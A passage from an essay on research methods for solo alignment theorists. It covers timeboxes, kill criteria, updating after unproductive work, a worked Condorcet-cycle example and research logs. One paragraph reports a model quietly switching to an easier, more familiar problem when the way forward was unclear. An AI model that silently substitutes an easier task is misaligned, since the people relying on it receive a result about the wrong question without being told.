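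In theoretical work, the quick tests are mostly counterexamples and simple cases. If the main claim has a counterexample, the theorist has to give up or make stronger assumptions. More often, the useful counterexample is to an intermediate step. Suppose a theorist hopes to prove that A implies C by showing that A implies B and B implies C. An example where B holds but C fails rules out this route, though A may still imply C. The theorist can look for such an example before spending two weeks trying to prove that A implies B.

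It also helps to ask what else an argument would prove. If it works equally well under an assumption that makes its conclusion false, the argument has a flaw. In the invented case, a proof that majority voting always produces a ranking would have to use the fact that the number of subagents is odd. Otherwise it would apply to two subagents with opposite rankings, who tie on every pair. Checking a draft proof for this takes a few minutes.

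Xu finds that looking for cases where an algorithm fails is generally much easier than the other modes, because by then the theorist has a precise algorithm and a precise idea of what it should do. Simple cases need more care, because a toy version that proves impossible, like the one with two hacked cameras, may have left out something that makes the real problem solvable. A theorist may therefore end a two-day timebox having ruled out a toy version and found a better question to work on.

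When several next steps look reasonable, Xu usually prefers exploring them in parallel to following one to the end. Work on one often helps with another, and the theorist is less likely to spend a month in a dead end. This is a reason to use a few short timeboxes at the start of a line of inquiry and longer ones later.

### Depth, restarts and time away from the desk

Steinhardt's rule and vectoring both depend on the researcher knowing where the risks are. But in *Michael Bernstein*, a page of notes on one of Bernstein's talks, Andy Matuschak writes that much of the time he can't tell which part of a project is riskiest, and that he is fooling himself when he tries to map it out. He still wants short cycles of asking and answering questions.

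This objection is stronger for theory than for the projects Steinhardt and Miranda describe. An ordering rule can work with rough probabilities, but it can't rank a risk that nobody has thought of. In agent foundations, the most important risk may be that the whole formalism is about the wrong thing, and no lemma on the list would reveal that. Short timeboxes limit how long a theorist can work from a mistaken list, which is roughly Matuschak's conclusion.

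*Cultivating depth and stillness in research* (Matuschak, 2022) is about a different problem, concentration. Matuschak, a design researcher, quotes the mathematician William Thurston's description of mathematics as staring at a "fog of muddle and confusion" until it clears. When progress is slow, Matuschak notices himself flinching away to something he can complete, such as a prototype, more background reading or an unimportant detail. He flinches more when he sees the problem as a task, and less when he is curious about it.

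A timebox is designed to turn a problem into a task, so it could make the flinching worse. It also gives the theorist a respectable reason to leave a confusing problem when staying with it would be hardest. If someone's last three timeboxes all ended in "change approach", the approaches may have been fine. Nanda similarly says that people who switch constantly without exploring anything properly learn nothing. But he also warns that different people need different advice, and says that those who get stuck in rabbit holes need to get better at moving on.

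Matuschak himself works to a timer, but at the end of each interval he takes a short break and goes back to the same problem. To compare interval lengths, he picked one at random each morning for 40 days, either 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes, with five-minute breaks in between, and rated his own focus. On days with the two longer intervals he got almost an extra hour of work done. Shallow focus was about twice as common with 55-minute intervals as with 25-minute ones, though in the first two hours of the day the length made no noticeable difference. Breaks also took more time than he expected. With 25 minutes on and five off, they should have taken 17% of the time, but they took 28% because he needed a few minutes to finish up and settle back in.

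The experiment had one subject, who rated himself and knew which interval he was using. It also measured restarts after five minutes, when the work was still fresh. Picking up a half-finished proof after three weeks on something else must be far harder. Matuschak finds that even reading about another topic during a break makes it harder to return. This is a reason for theorists to run a two-day timebox on consecutive days instead of spreading sixteen hours over a month, and to avoid alternating between two questions in one morning.

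Some ideas come only after the theorist has stopped working, as Darwin's did in the carriage. Psychologists call this incubation. Matuschak leaves room for it by walking without podcasts so that his mind can wander. Darwin's story doesn't show how often a break helps, but a break is easy to add. The theorist can stop work when the timebox ends and wait until the following morning to decide what to do next, or until after a weekend if the choice is between shelving a question and dropping it.

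### When a model can prove the lemma

AI systems can now do much of the work that used to fill a theorist's longest timeboxes. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides mathematical research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The AI agents Liu describes are built for problem solving and verification.

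A theorist who can state a lemma precisely can often hand it to an AI system to prove. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test for AI. Experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and most assessors accepted six of Google DeepMind's. Models have improved a good deal since then. Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu works on, needs only the statement as input. One agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas, and a second agent checks it for errors and gaps without seeing the first agent's reasoning. They repeat this until the second agent finds none. In examples that Liu selected, Rethlas took 44 minutes for a proof about algebraic groups and about five hours for a counterexample in combinatorics. A larger system took about five days on another combinatorics problem.

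A theorist can do something else while a model works on a step, so the T in Steinhardt's formula should count only the theorist's own time. This can reverse the order of the steps. In his first example, the 12-hour calculation is routine but tricky, which makes it a good candidate for a model. If the theorist needs only 15 minutes to check the result and the chance of success is still 90%, the failure rate rises from 0.009 to about 0.42 an hour, and the calculation moves ahead of the unfamiliar two-hour step.

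Checking can take much longer than 15 minutes. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) describes asking a model to prove a statement by a particular method. The first of the argument's four steps contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect proofs. Pixton spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument without the model. A timebox of an hour or two for checking, set before reading the answer, would have saved most of those days without losing the observation.

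Asking another model to check helps only partly. Liu reports that three leading models reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds and missed an error that a specialised checking agent then found. A Lean proof removes most of the checking, but the theorist still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Mathematicians argued over this in September, when OpenAI released a Lean-checked result about the Navier–Stokes equations.

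Pixton's routine is probably the easiest to copy. Before taking a break, Pixton writes a self-contained description of the subproblem and sends it to a model, which can take up to three hours to reply. Often, writing the description clears up the confusion and the model isn't needed. A theorist could do the same at the end of each day, working from a list of precisely stated questions. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written when models were much weaker, urged alignment theorists to prepare 100 to 1,000 such questions each, to avoid wasting a week or two deciding what to ask when better provers arrived.

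Mathematicians disagree about how much time AI saves them. In August 2026 Pixton estimated an overall speed-up of no more than about 15%, because the bottleneck is still Pixton's own understanding. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, who did routine work in one day that would previously have taken weeks. It also describes how Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, twice saw a model solve a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. Part of the difference is that many of Pixton's problems have the form "find a good formula for X", and models did worse on those than on "prove or disprove Y". Much of agent foundations looks like Pixton's kind of problem, at least until someone has settled the definitions. However, Pixton's August estimate may already be too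 low.

That leaves definitions as the main use of the theorist's own time. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem whose statement and proof were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. Models can help here too. In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, theorists studying networks of learning agents describe giving a model an informal hunch and getting back precise definitions, a theorem and a proof. The translation had mistakes but was a great first draft. So a theorist no longer has to write every definition from scratch, but still has to judge whether each one captures what they care about.

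A model can also change the question without any notice. *The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026) describes using a model for several months on a long geometry project. The model could supply the relevant theorems, but when the way forward was unclear it sometimes switched to an easier, more familiar problem nearby. Hofer now instructs it to keep to the intended direction and to treat "do you agree?" as a request to look for mistakes. He decides himself whether to pursue or abandon a direction. An alignment theorist could likewise get a correct proof about the wrong notion of agency. A simple safeguard is to compare the model's answer with the question written at the start of the timebox.

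Some people close to alignment theory already work this way. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), written during an extension of the MATS programme, models a person as a series of selves who can work against one another. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. A solo theorist choosing between three definitions of a unified agent could spend the first day of a two-day timebox writing down what each should imply. An AI model could try to prove or refute those claims overnight, and the theorist could spend the second day deciding which answers matter.

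### The invented case: search before proof

The theorist studying majority votes has planned to spend the first week working through the 36 cases with three subagents and three options. On Monday morning, the theorist is tempted to skip them and try to prove that a majority always produces a ranking, because a general proof would make a much better post.

The theorist treats the 36 cases as a search for a counterexample. It should take two days, and there seems to be a 50% chance that none turns up. The proof would take about 15 days, with a 70% chance of success if the claim survives the search. The failure rates are:

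- search: −ln(0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.35 per day
- proof: −ln(0.7) / 15 ≈ 0.02 per day

The search goes first, and ranking the two by expected time saved gives the same order. The search has a 50% chance of saving 15 days, for an expected saving of 7.5 days, while the proof has a 30% chance of saving two days, for an expected saving of 0.6. The search would still go first, though only just, if the theorist were 95% sure that no counterexample existed.

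A short program could check all 36 cases in under a second. The theorist decides to do them by hand anyway and to run the program at the end to catch slips, because the way a case fails, if any do, may suggest what condition to look for. The note for the timebox reads:

- **Question:** is there a case among the 36 where the majority preferences don't form a ranking?
- **Answer:** a table of all 36 cases, with the three majority results written out for any that fail.
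- **Length:** Monday and Tuesday, with the decision on Wednesday morning.
- **Extension:** one day at most, and only to finish the table.

The last line is there because this work is easy to measure. If the theorist has done 24 cases by Tuesday evening, the other 12 should take one more day at the same pace. On Monday afternoon the theorist wonders what happens with four options, writes the question on a separate list, and goes back to the table.

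## Kill criteria for a line of inquiry

At the end of a timebox, the theorist has to decide whether to go on. By then they have spent days on the approach and want it to work. With a kill criterion, they make part of that decision at the start, before they are invested in the answer.

### A state and a date

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, popularised the term in her book *Quit* (2022). The quotation site Quotewise gives her formula as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." In *Kill Criteria*, the blogger elliotrobia quotes one of her examples, from the software company mParticle, where the date was the next sales meeting and the state was having an executive from the potential customer in the room. If no executive had come to the first few meetings, the salesperson offered to bring one from mParticle to the next meeting if the customer would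 do the same, and dropped the deal if the customer refused.

Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, an entry in an online catalogue of decision methods, distinguishes a kill criterion, which ends a commitment, from a tripwire, which looks similar but only triggers a review. "If I find a counterexample to this lemma by Friday, I'll drop the approach" is a kill criterion. "If I haven't proved this lemma by Friday, I'll spend the afternoon deciding whether to go on" is a tripwire.

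Duke's formula treats "have" and "haven't" conditions alike, but they are very different for a theorist. A counterexample shows that a claim is false, whereas the lack of a proof may partly reflect working time lost to illness or a broken laptop. So a discovery can safely end a line of inquiry, but a missing result should normally trigger a review, unless a working approach would almost certainly have produced that result by then, in which case its absence can also end the inquiry.

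Product on Purpose also lists ways that kill criteria go wrong. "If it's clearly not working" is too vague, because it postpones deciding what counts as not working. An exact threshold can be a guess, as when a theorist plans to drop a definition that handles fewer than seven of ten examples but can't say why seven. Writing a criterion is a waste of time for a decision that is easy to reverse, like trying out a notation for an afternoon. But the hardest part is following the criterion once it is met.

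Nobody forces a solo theorist to follow their own kill criteria. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989), a study of a real organisation, found conditional support for having someone other than the person who started a project decide whether it continues. A solo theorist can't hand over the decision entirely, but they can ask someone else whether the state named in the criterion has been reached. This is easy to answer if the criterion is specific enough. The podcast Coaching for Leaders summarises Duke's advice as finding someone who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings.

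### Why write it beforehand

The usual reason for setting kill criteria is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because you chose it. A related tendency is the sunk cost effect, in which you are more inclined to continue because you have already spent money, time or effort you can't recover.

In a classic experiment, Staw (1976) asked 240 undergraduates to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others were told that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results in which the funded division had done either well or badly, and split a further $20 million between the two. When the first investment had failed, participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it significantly more than those who had not. According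 to Bazerman's (1984) summary, responsibility made no such difference when the investment had succeeded. The combined effect of responsibility and failure was fairly small, accounting for about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

Later attempts to repeat it have mostly disappointed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same scenario in Polish to 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. People put more money into the division that was doing better. Staw's participants had to justify their first choice in writing, a step Białek and colleagues left out. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed the original more closely, with 400 participants. The table gives the average amount,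 in millions of dollars, that went to the division funded the first time.

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| The division did well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| The division did badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People favoured their own earlier choice whether it had succeeded or failed, and everyone moved money away from a failing division. So the replication supports a general attachment to one's own decisions, but not Staw's claim that failure makes the attachment stronger. A third attempt, from 2022, had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

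The best evidence for kill criteria comes from *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), which compared several ways of getting people to give up on losing investments. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. Product on Purpose describes the finding about minimum targets as the closest thing to a direct test of kill criteria. It adds that the participants were business students in investment role-plays, and that those who set targets were readier to cut their losses than a control group. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, which failed, but it tested accountability for the process or the outcome, not minimum targets, so the finding about targets rests on a single experiment.

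There are further reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to theory. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most escalation studies use hypothetical scenarios, whereas theorists spend months of their own time. Theorists also invest mental effort instead of money. Bogdanov (2026) describes an apparent sunk cost effect for mental effort that a series of direct replications failed to find, and says researchers still dispute whether it exists. Finally, a theorist decides every morning whether to continue, and McCain (1986) found little evidence that escalation persists when people invest repeatedly.

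A simpler reason to write the criterion first, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is that the theorist doesn't yet know the result and so can't fit the rule to it. Afterwards, they can always call a counterexample "degenerate" and exclude it. Sometimes this is good mathematics, which makes it hard to tell when it is an excuse. The theorist can settle this in advance by specifying in the criterion which cases count, for example any group with at least three subagents.

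### Criteria that suit theory

A salesperson can see whether an executive is in the room. Theorists need states that are nearly as easy to check.

| Criterion | What counts as meeting it | What it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to a step that everything depends on | A specific case, written out in full, that satisfies the step's assumptions but not its conclusion | Every argument that uses the step as stated |
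| An impossibility proof | A proof that nothing can satisfy all the requirements that the theorist listed as essential | Every approach that keeps those requirements |
| A definition that admits only trivial examples | A proof that everything satisfying the definition belongs to a class that the theorist had already called trivial | That definition |
| A result already known | A published theorem that implies the planned one, with assumptions that are no stronger | The attempt to prove it |
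| No argument that success would matter | By the set date, no written paragraph that names a question the result would help someone answer | The line of inquiry, even if the mathematics is going well |

To use the first criterion, the theorist has to know which steps are essential. They can write the argument as a numbered list and cross out one step at a time. If the conclusion still follows without a step, or can be reached another way, a counterexample to that step only requires repairing the argument.

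An impossibility proof rules out a line of inquiry only where its assumptions hold. The proof about Xu's two hacked cameras rules out only the toy version of the problem, because real hacks need not always happen together. A theorist who hasn't listed the essential requirements in advance can get around almost any impossibility proof by dropping whichever assumption is inconvenient.

The third criterion often takes only a few lines to check. Suppose the theorist in the invented case had defined a unified group as one whose members vote unanimously on every pair of options. Two subagents who agree on every pair have the same ranking, so the only unified groups would be copies of a single agent. The definition is consistent and easy to work with, but it excludes groups whose subagents have different aims.

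The theorist needs to compare a known result exactly with the one they are trying to prove, because a theorem about finite sets may not settle the infinite case. If the two match, the theorist can no longer publish the result as new but can build on the existing proof. An early date makes sense for this criterion, since searching the literature usually takes much less work than proving the theorem again. The search should include neighbouring fields, which may have the same result under another name.

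The last criterion is the most subjective, but a theorist can apply it before doing any mathematics. Hobbhahn often sees early that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded, and drops it. Asking which question the result would help to answer is fairer than asking for a practical application, which would rule out nearly all work on foundations because it rarely leads directly to a safer AI system.

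### Discouragement and refutation

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt sets a high standard for ruling out an idea. He says that neither thinking "this doesn't seem like it will work" nor losing motivation after a few failed attempts is enough. These feelings may justify a small change in the probability that the idea works, but he finds them much less reliable than a solid argument that it is doomed.

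Steinhardt's reason is that an approach usually has many versions. If a proof has three steps and there are ten ways to attempt each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A theorist who tries one and fails has ruled out 0.1% of the approach. If the steps were independent, the theorist could just try the 30 ways separately, but Steinhardt finds that the steps usually depend on one another. For example, the strength of the bound from one step may determine how much the next step has to prove.

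Nobody can try 1,000 versions, so Steinhardt asks why each attempt failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all had the same flaw, although he had enough information to see it after a couple of weeks. A theorist whose third attempt has just failed should probably write down the three reasons side by side before starting a fourth.

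When Steinhardt feels that an approach is hopeless, he tries to prove that it is, and if he can't, he often ends up more optimistic than before. In theoretical work, this might mean spending a day looking for a counterexample to a lemma that the theorist has been unable to prove, which is useful whether or not they find one.

Many approaches in alignment theory are too loosely stated for anyone to prove them hopeless, so a theorist who stopped only after a refutation might never stop. Theorists can stop working on an idea without claiming to have ruled it out, provided they record whether they refuted it or only set it aside. To decide whether to stop, they need some idea of how much weight to give a lack of progress.

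### What silence shows

Suppose the theorist thinks an approach works with probability p. If it does work, it will show some sign of this within the timebox with probability q. The sign might be a proof of a special case. Suppose also that an approach that doesn't work never shows such a sign. A timebox can then end in silence in two ways:

- the approach works but hasn't shown it yet, with probability p(1 − q)
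- the approach doesn't work, with probability 1 − p

These add up to 1 − pq, so after a silent timebox the probability that the approach works is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, this is 0.12 / 0.82, or about 0.15. If a second, independent timebox also shows no sign of progress, the theorist applies the formula to this result and gets about 0.06.

The answer depends heavily on q. The table keeps p at 0.3.

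| q | After one silent timebox | After two | Silent timeboxes needed to fall below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1 |

With week-long timeboxes, one theorist would give up after a week and another after twenty, although they agreed about the approach's chances at the start. Neither has much basis for their value of q. The natural way to estimate it is to count how many past approaches that worked showed a sign in the first timebox, but a solo theorist may have only three of these. If two of the three showed an early sign, q could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and a timebox with no sign would leave the approach's probability of working anywhere from 26% to 4%.

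The theorist can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a better sign. "Some progress on the theorem" could mean anything, so its q is unknowable. But if a method can prove the theorem for every group, it should certainly handle a group of three, and a competent person could probably check that in two days. That puts q close to 1, so a missing result is strong evidence against the method. This is the exception mentioned earlier, where a missing result can serve as a kill criterion instead of a tripwire.

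Two timeboxes are rarely independent, contrary to the formula's assumption. Whatever blocked the theorist in the first week, such as not knowing a theorem from another field, will probably still block them in the second. In the extreme case, a second timebox without a promising sign adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.15. Approaches that don't work can also show promising signs. If such an approach would show one 30% of the time, one timebox without a sign lowers the probability only to about 0.20, and seeing a sign no longer proves that the approach works.

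People with relevant experience do seem to reason roughly this way. Garland (1990) gave geologists oil-drilling scenarios that varied in how many wells had already come up dry. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another, and the less likely they thought it was to produce oil. University students showed a much weaker trend in the same direction, which wasn't statistically significant. A geologist probably learns more from a dry well than a theorist learns from a week without a proof, so theorists can't count on the same instinct.

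Hobbhahn uses a question that is common in grant-making: how likely is it that exploring further would change your final decision? Only a sign of progress would change the decision of a theorist who is inclined to stop, and the chance of seeing one in the next timebox is p × q. In the example, that chance is 18% at the start, 9% after one timebox without one, and 4% after two. At 4%, another week of work will almost certainly leave the theorist still inclined to stop.

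### Rare ideas that look dead

A low chance of success isn't always a reason to drop an idea. An idea with a 6% chance is a better bet than one with a 60% chance if its success would be worth twenty times as much and both take equally long. Alignment theory may depend on a few such ideas, and a theorist with strict criteria could drop all of them. Someone using two-week timeboxes would have judged Darwin's long wait for a mechanism a failure.

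Some evidence suggests that people quit too early. Heath (1995) found many situations in which sunk costs lead people to stop investing when they should continue, and warned that ignoring this could lead to bad advice about limiting escalation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of sunk cost bias mostly come from organisations, and that in individuals the bias may help with learning. That seems plausible for mathematics, since someone who drops every proof at the first serious difficulty will never learn what it takes to finish one.

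Shelving an idea answers part of this objection. The note should record why the work stopped, how far it got, and what would justify returning to it, such as a proof of a particular lemma or a new technique from another field. The idea then takes up no time until something changes. Shelving doesn't help if the idea needs only another month of hard thought, because no outside event will prompt a return to it.

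The theorist can keep setting aside a little time for that kind of idea. Half a day a month adds up to three days over a six-month grant, which is not much for an idea that might be important. But much of each half-day will go on remembering where things stood, and ten such ideas would take up a full working week every month, so one or two is a sensible limit.

Kill criteria are probably most useful when they are based on reasons instead of moods. A bad week doesn't meet a criterion such as "a counterexample with at least three subagents", so the criterion gives the theorist a reason to continue as well as to stop. This matters because people seem to err in both directions. According to Coaching for Leaders, Duke thinks we tend to quit too early when things are going well and too late once we have built up sunk costs.

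Being willing to drop a line of inquiry also makes it easier to start one. In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, Duke points out that few people would go on a first date if they had to marry the other person. Steinhardt similarly says that the purpose of ruling out research ideas systematically is partly to make it practical to try ones that will probably fail.

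Dropping a line of inquiry is harder than folding a poker hand because the theorist then has to find a new idea. Professional poker players fold about 75% of the time, according to Coaching for Leaders, but they get another hand in a minute or two. Steinhardt reports that since he began ruling ideas out early, coming up with more is usually what holds him up.

Any kill criterion that suits a six-month grant would rule out an idea that needs two years of full-time work before it shows any promise. That is mainly a problem with the length of the grant, and a theorist who believes in such an idea should look for longer funding instead of writing a weaker criterion.

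### The invented case: a vote that goes in a circle

Before starting on the 36 cases on Monday, the theorist adds a line to the timebox note:

- **Kill criterion:** if by Tuesday evening I have found a case where the majority preferences don't form a ranking, I'll stop trying to show that majority voting makes every group act like one agent.

On Tuesday morning the theorist reaches a case in which the first subagent ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B.

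| Choice | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each subagent has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so the group has no favourite. The outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the group votes on A and B first and the winner then faces C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

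The criterion is met, but the theorist finishes the table anyway. The other subagents' rankings produce a circle in only two of the 36 cases, and those two are the same case with the second and third subagents swapped. The result is still grounds for ending the line of inquiry, because one such case was enough to meet the criterion, even if such cases are rare.

The theorist then asks Steinhardt's question, whether the failure is specific to this case or has a wider cause. Adding two subagents with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing, because they cancel out on every pair. Repeating this gives a circle for five subagents, seven, or any larger odd number. Extra options don't help either, since every subagent can rank them below A, B and C. So the failure isn't limited to small groups, and working on larger ones won't rescue the original claim.

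On Wednesday morning the theorist crosses out majority voting as a general account of how subagents become one agent. Shelving it would be pointless, because no later discovery will remove the circle in the majority's preferences. The wider question of when a group of subagents acts like a single agent is still open. The six-month goal also stands, since it was to find a condition on the subagents' rankings that guarantees a consistent majority. The theorist now has 34 cases that such a condition could allow and two that it must exclude.

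## Daily research logs

A theorist needs notes made at the time to see whether three attempts failed for the same reason, or how long the last proof took. Keeping a research log takes a few minutes a day and provides those notes, but it only helps if the theorist rereads it.

### What goes into an entry

| Part of the entry | Example | What the theorist can do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does lemma 2 hold for infinite sets? | Notice if the work has drifted to an easier question |
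| Prediction | 70% yes; if not, the limit step will break | Find out how good their hunches are |
| What they tried | Induction on the size of the set, then a limit | Avoid trying it again by accident |
| Result | Works for every finite set, no proof for the limit | Continue without redoing the finite case |
| Reason for failure | The bound grows with the size of the set | Compare it with the reasons for other failures |
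| Next step | Look for a counterexample among the whole numbers | Start work quickly the next morning |
| Time | Estimated 3 hours, took 5 | Correct future estimates |

The theorist writes the question, the prediction and the time estimate before starting, and the rest at the end of the day.

A theorist can easily skip the prediction in a log entry, but can't honestly add it after seeing the result. *Advice and Resources for New Machine Learning Researchers* warns against "HARKing", or hypothesizing after the results are known, and its author admits to having done it. Theorists can do the same with lemmas, since it is easy to believe after finding a counterexample that you always had doubts. Writing the prediction as a numerical probability helps because "probably true" is compatible with almost any outcome.

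The reason given for a failure has to be specific, such as "The argument needs the two events to be independent, and they aren't," rather than just "Couldn't prove it." A theorist who doesn't know the reason can write that down, along with the line where they got stuck.

### Three published routines

Mohamed Omar's *Tracking Research Progress* (2009), written for the American Mathematical Society's graduate student blog, addresses the stress of seeming to get nowhere. Omar recommends ending each day by writing down any results, however minor, any conjectures, a summary of conversations with other mathematicians, and thoughts on how a talk connects to your problem. The conjectures give you something to work on in the following days. Omar also suggests rereading the entries every few weeks. The conversations and talks depend on having colleagues, so a solo theorist might replace them with papers,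 replies to their posts and exchanges with a language model.

The best-known routine in machine learning comes from John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020). When he wrote the guide in 2017, Schulman had kept a notebook through five years of graduate school and two at OpenAI. Each day, he records what he is doing, his ideas and his experimental results. Every week or two, he rereads the entries and summarizes his findings, insights, code written and next steps. He often then checks whether he followed up on everything in the previous summary. He keeps ideas for other projects on a separate list.

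Schulman says he often fills in a missing piece of a puzzle while rereading his log, which would be just as valuable in theoretical work. His headings need more adapting for theorists, who could replace findings with examples and counterexamples, and code with changes to definitions.

*Logging Research* describes a log that a researcher started after reading Schulman's guide. Each day's page has sections for what to do next, what was done, and random ideas. Unfinished tasks move to the next day's page, and weekly reviews go on separate pages. None of the three routines explicitly includes making predictions, so a theorist who copies one will have to add that step.

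### Getting back into a problem

Someone returning to a proof after three weeks needs to know exactly where they stopped. A next step such as "Check whether the bound in line 4 still holds when the set is empty" gives them something to do in the first five minutes, whereas "Continue with lemma 2" leaves them to work out what continuing means. Copying out the current definitions before a long break also helps. In agent foundations these may have changed several times since the last full draft, and an argument that worked for one version may not work for the next.

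Writing an entry can also help a stuck theorist make progress without taking a break. In *work journal* (2018), a researcher describes being stuck on one problem for weeks. He knew from hundreds of attempts to email his adviser that he usually found his mistake about halfway through the message, so he started a journal instead of writing emails he never sent. Pixton's habit of writing out a subproblem for a language model works in much the same way, and neither method depends on getting an answer.

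### Failures with a common cause

Steinhardt doesn't say whether he kept a log during the months when his approaches all failed for the same reason. But he already had the information he needed, so a log would have helped only if he had looked at the failures together.

Suppose a theorist's entries over two weeks give these reasons for three failures:

- The proof only works if the agent knows its own goal.
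- The agent has to predict its own choice before making it.
- The example breaks when the agent is unsure how it will reason tomorrow.

Each of three failed proofs can look like a separate technical problem on the day it fails. Read together in the log, the failures may suggest that the whole approach assumes an agent with complete knowledge of itself. A fourth proof that makes the same assumption will probably fail too.

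The easiest way to notice that approaches keep failing for the same reason is to copy the reasons into a single list during the weekly review. But a theorist who misunderstands the problem may write down the same wrong reason three times, so a repeated reason is worth testing, for example by trying to prove that no approach with the same assumption can work.

### Estimates and actual times

Steinhardt says that when he has been practising, his estimates of how long tasks will take are off by about 30% on average, with some much larger misses. He recommends estimating each task and recording the actual time in a daily log, and he thinks people can improve within a few weeks. He doesn't give his error without practice, so it isn't clear how much the log helps.

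How much a 30% error on each task affects a whole plan depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. Suppose a plan has ten tasks, each estimated at one hour. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be over or under, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 10%, or one hour. If every task runs 30% over, the total is 13 hours. The students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study were closer to the second case, taking about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted.

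The theorist can check their time estimates by dividing the total time taken by the total time estimated. If the result is 1.6, they can multiply the next estimate by 1.6. Separate figures for reading, working through examples and writing are better, because someone may estimate one accurately and another badly.

Proofs are harder to include because the theorist abandons many of them, and an abandoned proof has no finishing time. Leaving out the abandoned proofs would make the record look too good, since the remaining ones would mostly be easy. The theorist should at least log the hours spent on each abandoned proof next to the original estimate.

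### What memory leaves out

In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, Shoshannah Tekofsky (2022) argues that retrospectives don't capture what doing research was like, because people remember selectively and tell biased stories about their work. A journal avoids this but is full of dead ends and lacks hindsight.

A record of dead ends is useful when deciding how to spend the next month. Schulman points out that someone who rereads several months of entries might realise they have been jumping between ideas and leaving projects half-finished. He expects a healthy record to include many small dead ends, but with most of the time spent on projects that produced a paper or blog post. In his experience of empirical machine learning, switching too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely.

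A log can also help the theorist decide how much a timebox with no sign of progress should count against an approach. If they note at the end of each timebox whether there was any such sign, they can later check how often their successful approaches showed one early. The record will still be small after six months, but without it the theorist would probably remember more readily the successes that began with an exciting first week.

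### Experiments on monitoring progress

The largest body of experimental evidence on tracking progress towards goals comes from *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016), which combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants. Each study randomly assigned people either to a comparison group or to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress, for instance with a diary or a pedometer.

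The programmes improved goal attainment by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this reduced the effect to 0.19, or about 58%. Harkin and colleagues think the correction may be too large, and found an effect of 0.33 when they counted only the larger studies.

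The effect also varied with how people did the monitoring.

| How people monitored their progress | Effect on goal attainment |
|---|---|
| Made a physical record | 0.43 |
| Made no record | 0.29 |
| Monitored in public | 0.55 |
| Monitored in private and reported to someone | 0.47 |
| Monitored in private and told no one | 0.19 |

Harkin and colleagues suggest that recorded information may be harder to ignore. But these figures compare studies that also differed in other ways. Researchers who asked people to write things down may have been more likely to ask them to do something else that helped.

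All but one of the studies looked at health goals, and 36% were about weight loss. The exception looked at how people spent their time. Someone on a diet can weigh themselves to see how far they have to go, but a theorist looking for a definition of agency has no comparable measure, and may find after a very good week that they are further from an answer than they thought.

The effect of monitoring also depends on what people monitor. People who monitored their behaviour, such as what they ate, changed that behaviour a good deal (0.79), but with no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Monitoring outcomes improved them (0.62). By analogy, a theorist who logs hours may well work longer without proving anything more. Counting finished examples and counterexamples is probably the closest a theorist can get to monitoring an outcome. Monitoring can also backfire. In one experiment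 that Harkin and colleagues describe, people with a meter for measuring their sun exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn.

A private log falls into the category with the smallest effect. The better argument for keeping one is that it helps researchers restart work, compare failures and correct estimates, though these experiments didn't test any of those benefits.

### Private and public logs

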